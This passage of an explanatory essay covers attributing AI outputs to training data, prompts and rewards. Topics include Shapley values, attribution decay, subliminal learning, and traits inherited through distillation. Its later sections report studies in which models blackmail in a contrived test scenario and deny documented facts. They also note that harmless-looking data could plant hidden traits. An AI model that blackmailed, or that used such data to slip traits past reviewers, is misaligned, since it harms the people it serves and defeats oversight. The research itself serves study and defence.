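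Smaller samples are more informative. If each document has a 25% chance of being in the sample, the probability that a given document matters rises to about 0.14. But nobody knows the threshold in advance, and a model trained on a quarter of the corpus differs from the original in many other ways.

Influence functions don't solve the problem either, because they estimate the effect of a small change to one document's weight. Dai and colleagues, who used influence functions to find the sentences from which a model learns grammar, acknowledge that the method may miss redundancy within a group. In the tests with invented facts, attribution methods found a smaller share of the supporting documents as the number of those documents grew.

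### Dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit for a joint result among its contributors. If a developer added the 40 documents to the training data one at a time, in random order, and trained a new model after each addition, the answer would become "Warsaw" at the tenth document. That document would get all the credit for that order. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Each document is equally likely to be tenth, so each gets 1/40.

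In general, the value for document *i* is

> φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

Here *n* is the number of documents, S runs over every set of documents that excludes *i*, and |S| is the size of the set. In the example, *v*(S) is 1 if a model trained with the documents in S answers "Warsaw", and 0 otherwise. The rest of the corpus stays fixed. The factor with the factorials is the probability that the documents in S come first in a random order and *i* comes next. The leave-one-out effect appears only in the term where S contains all the other documents, which has a weight of 1/40.

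Shapley proved that no other division meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the effect of the whole group.
- Two documents that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- A document that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If the result is the sum of two quantities, a document's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of each.

These conditions seem fair, but they don't specify what counts as one contributor, and the result depends on that. Suppose one website hosts 31 of the 40 documents and the other nine are each on a separate site. The large site gets 31/40 of the credit if each document counts as a contributor, but all of it if each site does, because its pages are enough without the other nine, and those nine are never enough without it.

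Paying authors by document would also reward copying. If one author posted 20 extra copies of her page, and the model learned from copies as it does from other pages, her share would rise from 1/40 to 21/60, or 35%. Every other author's share would fall to 1/60.

A share of 1/40 also doesn't mean that removing the document would make "Warsaw" 2.5 percentage points less likely. The calculation gives as much total weight to training sets with three of the documents as to sets with 39, but a developer who removes one page only cares about the set with the other 39.

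The equal shares in the example follow from symmetry, but real documents differ in length, clarity and position in training, so a researcher would have to train models to find their shares. Forty documents can form about 1.1 trillion sets, each of which needs at least one training run. For all the documents in C4, the number of sets has about 110 million digits.

Sampling random orders reduces the work, but not enough to make it practical. In the example, a researcher would need about 3,900 orders to estimate one document's share with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Training a new model after each added document would then take roughly 150,000 runs for one fact, even if the researcher already knew which 40 documents to test.

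### When any ten would have been enough

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that an effect has more causes than it needs. In the standard examples, each cause would have been enough by itself, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment. In the Curie example, any ten documents together would have been enough, and the corpus contains four times that many.

Overdetermination is a problem for the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern form of this idea to the philosopher David Lewis. The entry distinguishes overdetermination from *pre-emption*, in which one process produces the effect before a backup can, as when a second assassin holds his fire because the first has already shot. Lewis thought that cases of overdetermination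 make poor tests of a theory because, unlike cases of pre-emption, they don't elicit clear judgements.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's widely used definition of causation does give an answer. They describe a situation with variables and equations. In this case, each document has a variable, equal to 1 if the document is in the corpus, and the model learns the fact if the variables add up to at least 10. Under the 2001 definition and its 2005 update, a document can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other variables. Further conditions rule out changes that would give credit to irrelevant factors.

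By this definition, each of the 40 documents is a cause, because if 30 of the others were missing, the remaining ten would all be necessary. A soup recipe is not a cause, because the answer wouldn't depend on it no matter which documents were missing.

Calling all 40 documents causes doesn't show how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed measuring this with a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the Curie example,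 30 other documents would have to be removed first, so each document has a responsibility of 1/31. The 40 values add up to more than 1, so they can't be read as shares.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later changed the definition so that other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. All 40 documents are actually in the corpus, so the new definition doesn't allow us to suppose that 30 of them are missing. No single document is now a cause, but each is part of one, because any set of 31 documents is a cause. There are about 273 million such sets.

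| Measure | Result for one of the 40 documents |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 |
| Average effect in random half-samples | 0.0004 |
| Shapley value | 0.025 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.032 |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | A cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause, but not a cause |

The facts are the same in every row, so more experiments could not decide between the measures.

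The verdicts can also change if the equations include the order of training. If the model learns the fact from the first ten documents it sees and nothing new from the other 30, this is a case of pre-emption, similar to one Halpern discusses in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have. Under his 2015 definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. One can likewise hold fixed the fact that the model learned nothing from the last 30 documents. Removing any of the first ten would then prevent the model from learning, so each of those ten is a cause and the rest are not.

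Training is unlikely to be that simple, because models forget. The later documents may preserve the answer after the effect of the earlier ones has faded. To apply the definition to a real model, a researcher would have to know how learning and forgetting combine, and Halpern stresses that what counts as a cause under the definition depends on the chosen equations.

### Attribution decay in image models

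Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested whether removing one part of the training data matters less as the dataset grows. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps.

Each model is an ensemble of components that train separately on overlapping parts of the data, so that a removal doesn't require training a new model. At each step, the ensemble averages the components' predictions. An invented example with four components, A to D, shows how removal works.

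| Image | Components that train on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | C, D |

Switching off A and B removes all influence of image 1, because C and D were not trained on it. Between them, C and D were trained on all five other images. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. With 20 components and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations, which would be enough for the largest training set in the study.

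Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets. They generated images, then generated each one again from the same starting noise with different parts of the training data removed. Each removal took out one training image in 16 of the ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. The *counterfactual radius* of a generated image is the largest change that any one removal caused.

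The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern called *attribution decay*. In a fitted curve, training-set size accounted for 85% of the variation in the radius based on differences between pixels, and 59% for the radius based on differences in content, measured with a neural network.

One image is a smaller fraction of a larger training set, which might explain why the radius shrinks even without any redundancy. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the fraction removed was the same at every training set size. The radius still shrank as the training set grew, and it also shrank in models that follow text prompts.

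Switching off components differs slightly from retraining because it leaves a smaller ensemble. Dai and Gifford therefore also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch. They trained two on full sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, and each of the other 1,280 on one of these sets with a single image removed. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This is good evidence that the ensembles did not cause the trend, but it covers only very small training sets.

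Dai and Gifford generated 3,731 images with an ensemble trained on digits in pure black and white. For 14 of those images, removing any single training image left every pixel unchanged.

The study also shows that resemblance can be misleading. An image from a model trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the image considerably. An image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing Jones's works left the image almost unchanged.

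### Unattributable to one, attributable to many

Dai and Gifford conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute the outputs of today's diffusion models to a single image, person or artist. They are extrapolating, because commercial models train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest set they studied. Their conclusion also describes typical outputs, and may well not hold for the near-copies of training images that even very large models produce at a rate of around one in a million.

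A group of images can still be responsible for an output. In the Curie example, the answer is unattributable in Dai and Gifford's sense because removing any one document leaves it unchanged, yet it depends entirely on the 40 documents together. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their results don't rule out attribution to groups. They point out that an output always depends on the training set as a whole, so the open question is how small a responsible group can be. *GUDA* addresses this kind of question by estimating how an image model would behave if it had been trained without any images of a particular artistic style or type of object. It does this by briefly training the existing model further instead of retraining from scratch.

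It also matters whether an item means a file or a work. Kaptur's commentary for people who license images, *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, points out that removing a file does not remove the work it shows. A famous painting remains in a large corpus as other reproductions, crops and descriptions. A model that produces a recognisable copy of the painting must have learned it from some of these, even if no single file was necessary.

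The distinction could affect copyright cases. Access to a work is one element in proving infringement, and Dai and Gifford note that a developer might use unattributability to argue that a model had no access. In the Curie example, the developer could truthfully tell each of the 40 authors that the model would have given the same answer without her page, even though it would not have given that answer if all 40 had withheld their pages.

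The experiments did not include text. Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay occurs because large datasets encode the same features many times, and that it should therefore affect other models too. They also conjecture that, if this is right, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on language models. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) use a similar term for text, but they measure an output's novelty by searching the pretraining corpus for similar passages, not by removing any. Li and colleagues did remove passages of text in their leave-one-out experiment, but they used a corpus of only one size, so their results can't show whether the effects shrink as a corpus grows.

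Some text outputs could still depend on a single document, however large the corpus becomes. A larger corpus may contain more pages about Curie's birthplace, but it also contains more obscure facts that only one page states.

### Learning a construction from its relatives

The group of 40 documents is easy to define because they all state the same fact. Experiments on grammar suggest that a model can also learn something from text that contains no example of it.

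In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unexpectedly goes with a plural noun. They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, then trained others after removing the 2,448 sentences in which they had detected the construction. They replaced these with other sentences to keep the amount of training the same.

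A model passed a test item if it preferred a correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and those trained without any detected examples scored 47%. The examples therefore helped, but models trained without them still had much of the ability.

The detection program may have missed some examples. Misra and Mahowald tested whether these could explain the result by adding 300 phrases with a scrambled word order to the corpus, more than the number of real examples they thought the program could have missed. The models' scores hardly changed.

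Misra and Mahowald then looked for the text from which the models had learned the construction. Some common phrases also treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". When they removed these phrases as well as the direct examples, the models gave the construction a clearly lower probability. Removing a large amount of random text had less effect. Removing the related phrases but keeping the direct examples lowered the probability much less. Each source of evidence therefore partly substitutes for the other, so removing only one would underestimate its importance.

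Models also usually learned the construction better from direct examples with varied words than from a similar number of more repetitive ones. The 40-document example doesn't account for this difference, because only the number of documents matters in it.

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results. They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text and trained small models on the result. Each added sentence appeared up to 100 times. They tested the models on seven points of grammar, such as whether an invented noun goes with "herself" or "himself". The table shows the three types of evidence for one test sentence, with "wug" standing for the invented word.

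| Evidence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test sentence itself | "wug has devoted herself" | Generally learned |
| Same structure, other words | "wug is painting herself" | Learned for about half of the points |
| Different structure | "wug judges her work" | Rarely learned |

In one case, adding examples with a different structure made the models worse. The invented word was a verb that takes an object, but in the added sentences the object came before the verb, which came last. The models seem to have learned that nothing should follow the word.

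These results don't directly contradict those of Misra and Mahowald. Oba and colleagues tested whether models could learn the properties of a new word, whereas Misra and Mahowald tested a new arrangement of familiar words and used about six times as much text. But Oba and colleagues' results show that a model may learn nothing from documents that look relevant to a person. A researcher who counted every page that implies Curie's birthplace could therefore overestimate how many support the answer.

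In a further test, Oba and colleagues replaced artificial labels with made-up nouns that had normal spelling and plural endings. On three points of grammar, the models chose the right sentence 81% to 91% of the time without having seen the nouns. They probably relied on the final "s", a clue they could have learned from almost any page of English.

Dai and colleagues found more evidence that models learn grammar from a wide range of sentences. Of the 60,000 sentences with the highest estimated influence on a pattern, typically only 5.7% showed the pattern directly, and at most 34.1% did. Many of the others shared part of its structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped teach models to use "themselves" in more complicated sentences.

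They also suggest that the drop in accuracy after removing a fixed number of sentences can show how concentrated a model's evidence is. On sentences with the word "only", the models were right 82% of the time, but removing the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points more than removing random ones did. The models' apparent competence with "only" may therefore have depended on a fairly small part of the corpus. A small drop is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the sentences were unimportant or that others could replace them. In the Curie example, removing 30 documents would leave the answer unchanged, but removing one more would change it.

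### Measuring support as a whole

If many documents support an output, measuring their combined support may be more useful than looking for a few responsible ones. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) does this by estimating *density*, or how much of the training data lies close to a given test question.

In a controlled experiment, researchers added paraphrases of test questions to a model's fine-tuning data. This raised the density around those questions, and the size of the increase helped to predict how much the model improved. Because the researchers chose what to add, the experiment is causal evidence that extra support improves performance. It doesn't show which paraphrases mattered. Density can be estimated without knowing that, since one set of 40 pages about Curie's birthplace could give the same density as another set of 40.

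Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the density of pretraining data explained a significant part of the variation in how well a model predicted different texts. This is a correlation, so fame could confound it, as it can with word counts.

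## Causes that enter after pretraining

If a pretraining corpus has 40 pages about Marie Curie's birthplace, those pages can explain why a model associates her with Warsaw, but not why a chatbot answers in one word, adds a paragraph of Polish history or declines to answer. Such habits depend heavily on post-training, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes as the main stage at which a model's behaviour takes shape. Post-training relies on reward scores and on text from other models, neither of which will turn up in a search of the pretraining corpus.

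### How a reward changes an output

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The scores often come from a *reward model*, a separate network that has learned from examples of better and worse answers. Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

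> new odds of answer A against answer B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a metaphor about goblins, that such answers score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar ones, and that β is 0.05 (all numbers are invented). The odds of such a metaphor rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, so about one answer in 136 now contains one. The model learned the word "goblin" in pretraining, but the pretraining corpus did not change, so counting how often it mentions goblins can't explain the increase.

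A reward model also has its own training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the source of reward models' biases in that data, and suggests that standard training can magnify small quirks in it. A language model's habit may therefore come from a dataset it never trained on.

### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, which explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. OpenAI began investigating after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT had become too familiar. A safety researcher who kept seeing the two words suggested counting them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

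The rise in the word's use is correlated with the release of a new version, which can differ from the last in its data, its rewards and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Any of these could have caused the rise. Outsiders could have noticed it by asking both versions the same questions, but only OpenAI could count words across ChatGPT's real conversations.

Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI broke them down by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This is also a correlation, and finding it also required OpenAI's logs. People who choose Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games. The Nerdy system prompt also called for "playful use of language", which might produce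 goblin mentions without any special training.

The Nerdy prompt can't fully explain the rise in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, mentions also rose by 64% under the default personality, which didn't use that prompt. They rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

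According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't. One reward signal, intended for the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin", and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

This comparison is better than the earlier counts because OpenAI compared different answers to the same question. Since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, the reward is very probably a cause of the habit. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in general, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. One could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again, but the press accounts don't mention such a test. Outsiders can't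 make this comparison or run this test because they have neither the reward signal nor the outputs it scored.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it. Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses* reports that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This must be a different measurement from the changes between versions, which varied widely by setting. OpenAI's explanation is that a model picks up a habit under one prompt and writes answers that show it, and developers then use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples or preference data for later training.

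The parallel growth is again a correlation. Reuse would explain it, but the habit could also have spread without reuse, because reinforcement learning under one prompt changes the weights the model uses under every prompt. Separating the two explanations would require training one model with the reused outputs and one without them, and nobody outside OpenAI has the data to do this.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions dropped sharply once Nerdy was gone. But if Nerdy accounted for two thirds of them, retiring it would have cut them by about 66% without any change to the weights, as its users moved to settings with an ordinary rate. And because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, a later model without the habit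 wouldn't show which change had worked.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit, which fits the explanation. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they are relevant. Outsiders can repeat this intervention by running the model with and without the instruction, though it changes only the prompt.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

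OpenAI at least had a word to search for. In *subliminal learning*, data passes on a trait without showing any visible sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* the following year. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through its system prompt or by fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
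2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favors owls tends to pick the owl as its favorite animal. Harmful traits can also pass through numbers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes students that became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers after training on numbers from teachers that gave malicious ones, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researcher Alex Cloud told the magazine that even the model that generated the numbers can't identify the trait behind them better than chance.

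In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) collected 30,000 lists from each teacher model. When a teacher had a system prompt about loving a particular animal, students based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on its lists named that animal almost every time.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters in the original study missed some meaningful references to the trait. Such references are hard to rule out in prose but unlikely in a list of integers.

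### Why copying numbers can copy a preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains on the teacher's outputs will move in the teacher's direction. A simplified version of the argument shows why the subject of those outputs doesn't matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of slopes for how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight.

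1. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.
2. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by αJᵀJΔ, where α is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.
3. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ · αJᵀJΔ = α‖JΔ‖². This is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

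If Δ came from a training step that made "owl" more likely, a step that overlaps with Δ makes "owl" more likely as well.

In an invented example, a model has two weights. Its score for "owl" has slopes of 1 and 2 with respect to them, so a training step in favour of owls might change the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2) and raise the score by 0.5. The number the model writes has slopes of 1 and 0.5, so the teacher's number rises by 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step towards that number changes the student's weights by (0.1, 0.05). This raises the student's owl score by 0.2, although the student trained only on a number.

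In a separately trained model, the same weights would have different roles. If the slopes for "owl" were 1 and −2, for example, the same step would not change the owl score.

The argument covers small steps from a shared starting point and doesn't rule out transfer without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found such transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned students under many settings, along with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gap between those students and their matched controls. All the models are 160-million-parameter Pythia models.

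| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. In Pythia, though, it makes the effect far larger. The same list of numbers can therefore strongly affect a preference in one model and barely affect it in another, and you can't tell which from the text alone.

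Whether the trait transfers also depends on the training recipe. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student trained with plain gradient descent fitted the teacher's numbers about as well as one trained with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately, but didn't pick up the trait. Tang and colleagues did get the trait to transfer with plain gradient descent in a small Pythia model, using a much higher learning rate.

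Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers transfers the preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 lists, then filled new lists with random draws at those frequencies. In three Pythia models, the random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. Much of the transfer in these models therefore comes from a slight excess of certain numbers across the dataset, which a reader couldn't see in any single list. In four OLMo models, the random lists kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their arrangement seems to matter more in those models.

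### Inherited traits that survive filtering

Number lists are an artificial case, but developers routinely train models on other models' answers to ordinary questions, a practice called *distillation*. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that when the teacher model has a bad habit, deleting the answers that show it is often a surprisingly poor way to keep the student model from learning it.

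The DeepMind team took Gemini 3 Flash before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model showed two habits of the Gemini family: it doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When it was trained on the answers originally used for Olmo, it largely lost both habits. Only the answers differed between the two runs, so they caused the difference in behavior.

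The team then looked for the prompts responsible. The important ones were 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, for date confusion, and 540 where an answer involved role-play, for blackmail. Replacing the answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A third trait, expressing distress when the model was repeatedly told it was wrong, depended on the set of prompts and hardly at all on which model had answered them.

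*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the blackmail result with models anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time in the scenario, answered about 20,000 ordinary prompts. The student was a Nemotron model from Nvidia.

| Student's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None of the teacher's answers | 4.7% |
| All of the teacher's answers | 25.8% |
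| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts kept, with another model's answers | 8.7% |

Removing the 844 role-play prompts had no effect, but replacing their answers with a better-behaved model's eliminated most of the increase. These results are compatible if the remaining answers also carry enough of the teacher's tendencies to produce the increase without the role-play, while the better-behaved model's answers teach the student different tendencies. DeepMind's researchers note that this redundancy makes such traits a poor fit for training data attribution, which usually estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data.

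An investigator who reads only the suspicious documents can miss almost all of the cause of a behavior, as Conmy's experiment on censorship shows. The teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. A classifier checked all 20,000 training examples for material sensitive in China and flagged four. Trained without those four, the student, a small Llama model, still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training.

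Adding 660 prompts about China to the training data raised or lowered the share of facts the student denied, depending on which model answered them. The student denied 48% of the facts when the answers came from Qwen and about 5% when they came from an honest model. The honest answers fixed the problem, but this doesn't show where the denials came from, because all the original training data was still there. They may have come from text about politics in general.

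Stricter filters did little to reduce distress either. Conmy trained a Qwen model on answers from Gemma 3 27B, a model prone to expressing despair, after deleting every example in which a judge found any negative emotion. The Qwen model still expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers. Combining several judges' verdicts raised the number of deletions from 1,011 to 1,988 but lowered the average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

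The student may have identified itself as Gemma and imitated pretraining text about Gemma. Conmy removed every answer that named Google or its models and trained a new student. It no longer called itself Gemma, but its outputs expressed just as much distress.

It is still unclear what carries these traits. Conmy considers subliminal learning unlikely because the teacher and student came from different model families, but Tang and colleagues found transfer between families, which weakens this argument. The remaining answers could also contain mild forms of the trait that no judge recognises. Either way, someone who wanted to plant a trait in a model could use data that looks harmless to a reviewer.

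### Looking for a hidden trait in gradients

Gradient-based attribution doesn't depend on how a document reads, so it might work where reading fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using number lists with three models and three animals for each. They ranked the lists with EK-FAC and two simpler methods, then trained new students on lists from different parts of the ranking.

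EK-FAC worked well for a dog preference in Qwen2.5 3B. The top-scoring 30% of lists had as much effect as the full set, and so did the top 10% of individual tokens. The ranking was much less accurate for elephants in the same model. Ranking whole lists worked poorly for Llama 3.2 1B and hardly at all for Olmo 3 7B, apart from dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether to trust the scores.

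Scoring tokens usually worked better than scoring lists, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many lists. The best method overall compared teachers with different favourite animals, without using gradients, and picked out *divergence tokens*, the places where the teachers would generate different numbers. This requires access to the teachers, or at least a good idea of what trait to look for, and an investigator who has only a suspicious dataset may have neither.

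Gradients can also help identify a trait without first ranking the examples. Blank and colleagues found that much of a teacher's preference acts like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing its lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model with no special prompt, students trained on that model's lists acquired the preference. The gradients from the teacher's data also pointed slightly but consistently in the vector's direction.

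An auditor could compute a dataset's average gradient on the original model, before any fine-tuning, and look for a recognisable direction in it. Hadley and Gultepe found that these averages correlated with the hidden trait when they had created the teacher model with a steering vector, whereas the original model's activations on the same data did not. The average can show what the dataset as a whole would teach a model, but not which examples are responsible.

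## Separating the prompt, retrieved text and training data

Many chatbots search the web or a document collection before they answer, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If a chatbot has an encyclopedia article on Marie Curie in its input and says she was born in Warsaw, the answer could come from the article, from training, or from both. A user can test the article's effect by deleting it and asking again. Testing the effect of training documents requires training the model again, so researchers know much more about causes in the input than about causes in the corpus.

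### Removing a passage and running the model again

The simplest experiment measures a leave-one-out effect, as for training documents, but the item removed is a passage of the input:

> effect of a passage = *y*(full input) − *y*(input without the passage)

Here *y* could be the probability of "Warsaw". The weights stay fixed, so there is no variation between training runs to average out, and the result applies to the same model that gave the answer.

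Users of most commercial chatbots can't see token probabilities, so they have to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which adds sampling noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers "Warsaw" 97% of the time with the passage and 90% without it. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points, so the 7-point effect would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

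*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether a model can name the part of a prompt that most affects its answer. The researchers remove each of three parts in turn, and the part whose removal changes the answer most often counts as the correct choice. In one example, a mother and daughter work on a 360-piece puzzle, and the prompt asks how many hours they will need. The model answers "1" all five times. Without the request for hours, it usually answers "60", the number of minutes.

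### Estimating the effects of many passages

Testing 200 passages by removing one at a time takes 201 runs, including one with every passage present. This is practical for a short answer but slow for a chatbot with many users. As with training data, if two passages contain the same information, removing only one may leave the output unchanged even though the model used that information.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes passages at random instead. *Tokengeist* (2026), which applies the method to long conversations, gives a compact account of its settings:

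1. Divide the input into passages, such as sentences or documents.
2. Make 64 versions of the input, keeping each passage with a probability of 0.5.
3. For each version, compute the log-odds that the model gives its original answer.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which passages are present, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

A passage's weight in the linear model is its score. An example with invented numbers shows what this gains and loses. The input contains a biography and an encyclopedia article, both of which state a fact that the model did not learn in training. The log-odds of the right answer are 3 (a probability of 0.95) if either is present and −3 (0.05) if neither is. Ignoring the penalty, the best linear fit to many random removals gives these predictions:

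| Passages present | Log-odds of the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −1.5 |
| Biography only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Encyclopedia only | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 3 | 4.5 |

Each passage scores 3, although removing either one alone has no effect. A linear model can't represent the fact that either passage is enough, so all four of its predictions are wrong by 1.5.

The fit is often good on real text. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite on three models and three datasets with the linear datamodeling score, the measure used earlier for training data. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, whereas EK-FAC, the best method in the GPT-2 comparison, reached 0.39 for training documents. Part of the gap arises because the test removes random parts of the input, as ContextCite itself does. Even so, a researcher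 can check a score for a retrieved passage thousands of times in an afternoon, which is not possible for a page in C4.

A newer method estimates leave-one-out effects, the changes in output from removing each token, for every token of a prompt at once. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give each token a strength that can be lowered gradually. They describe the output's response to these changes with a linear term for each token and further terms for curvature and for interactions between tokens. The method computes all the linear terms exactly in one backward pass through the network. It estimates the other terms by varying all the strengths together in random combinations, then removes the few tokens with the least certain estimates one at a time to measure their effects directly.

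If the further terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called *stability*, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

> √(log(1/ε)) / ε

The formula does not depend on the length of the prompt, so for ε = 0.01 it gives about 215 whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. The true number of evaluations is some constant times this, and each takes more computation than an ordinary evaluation. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They tested the method on a model with one billion parameters and found behaviour consistent with stability.

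The method needs to compute gradients, so users of a hosted chatbot can't run it. Because it estimates leave-one-out effects, zero would be the correct score for both the biography and the encyclopedia article. Liaw and colleagues adapted the technique from Gunn's 2026 work on training data, in which every evaluation is a training run.

### Citations that are correct but not faithful

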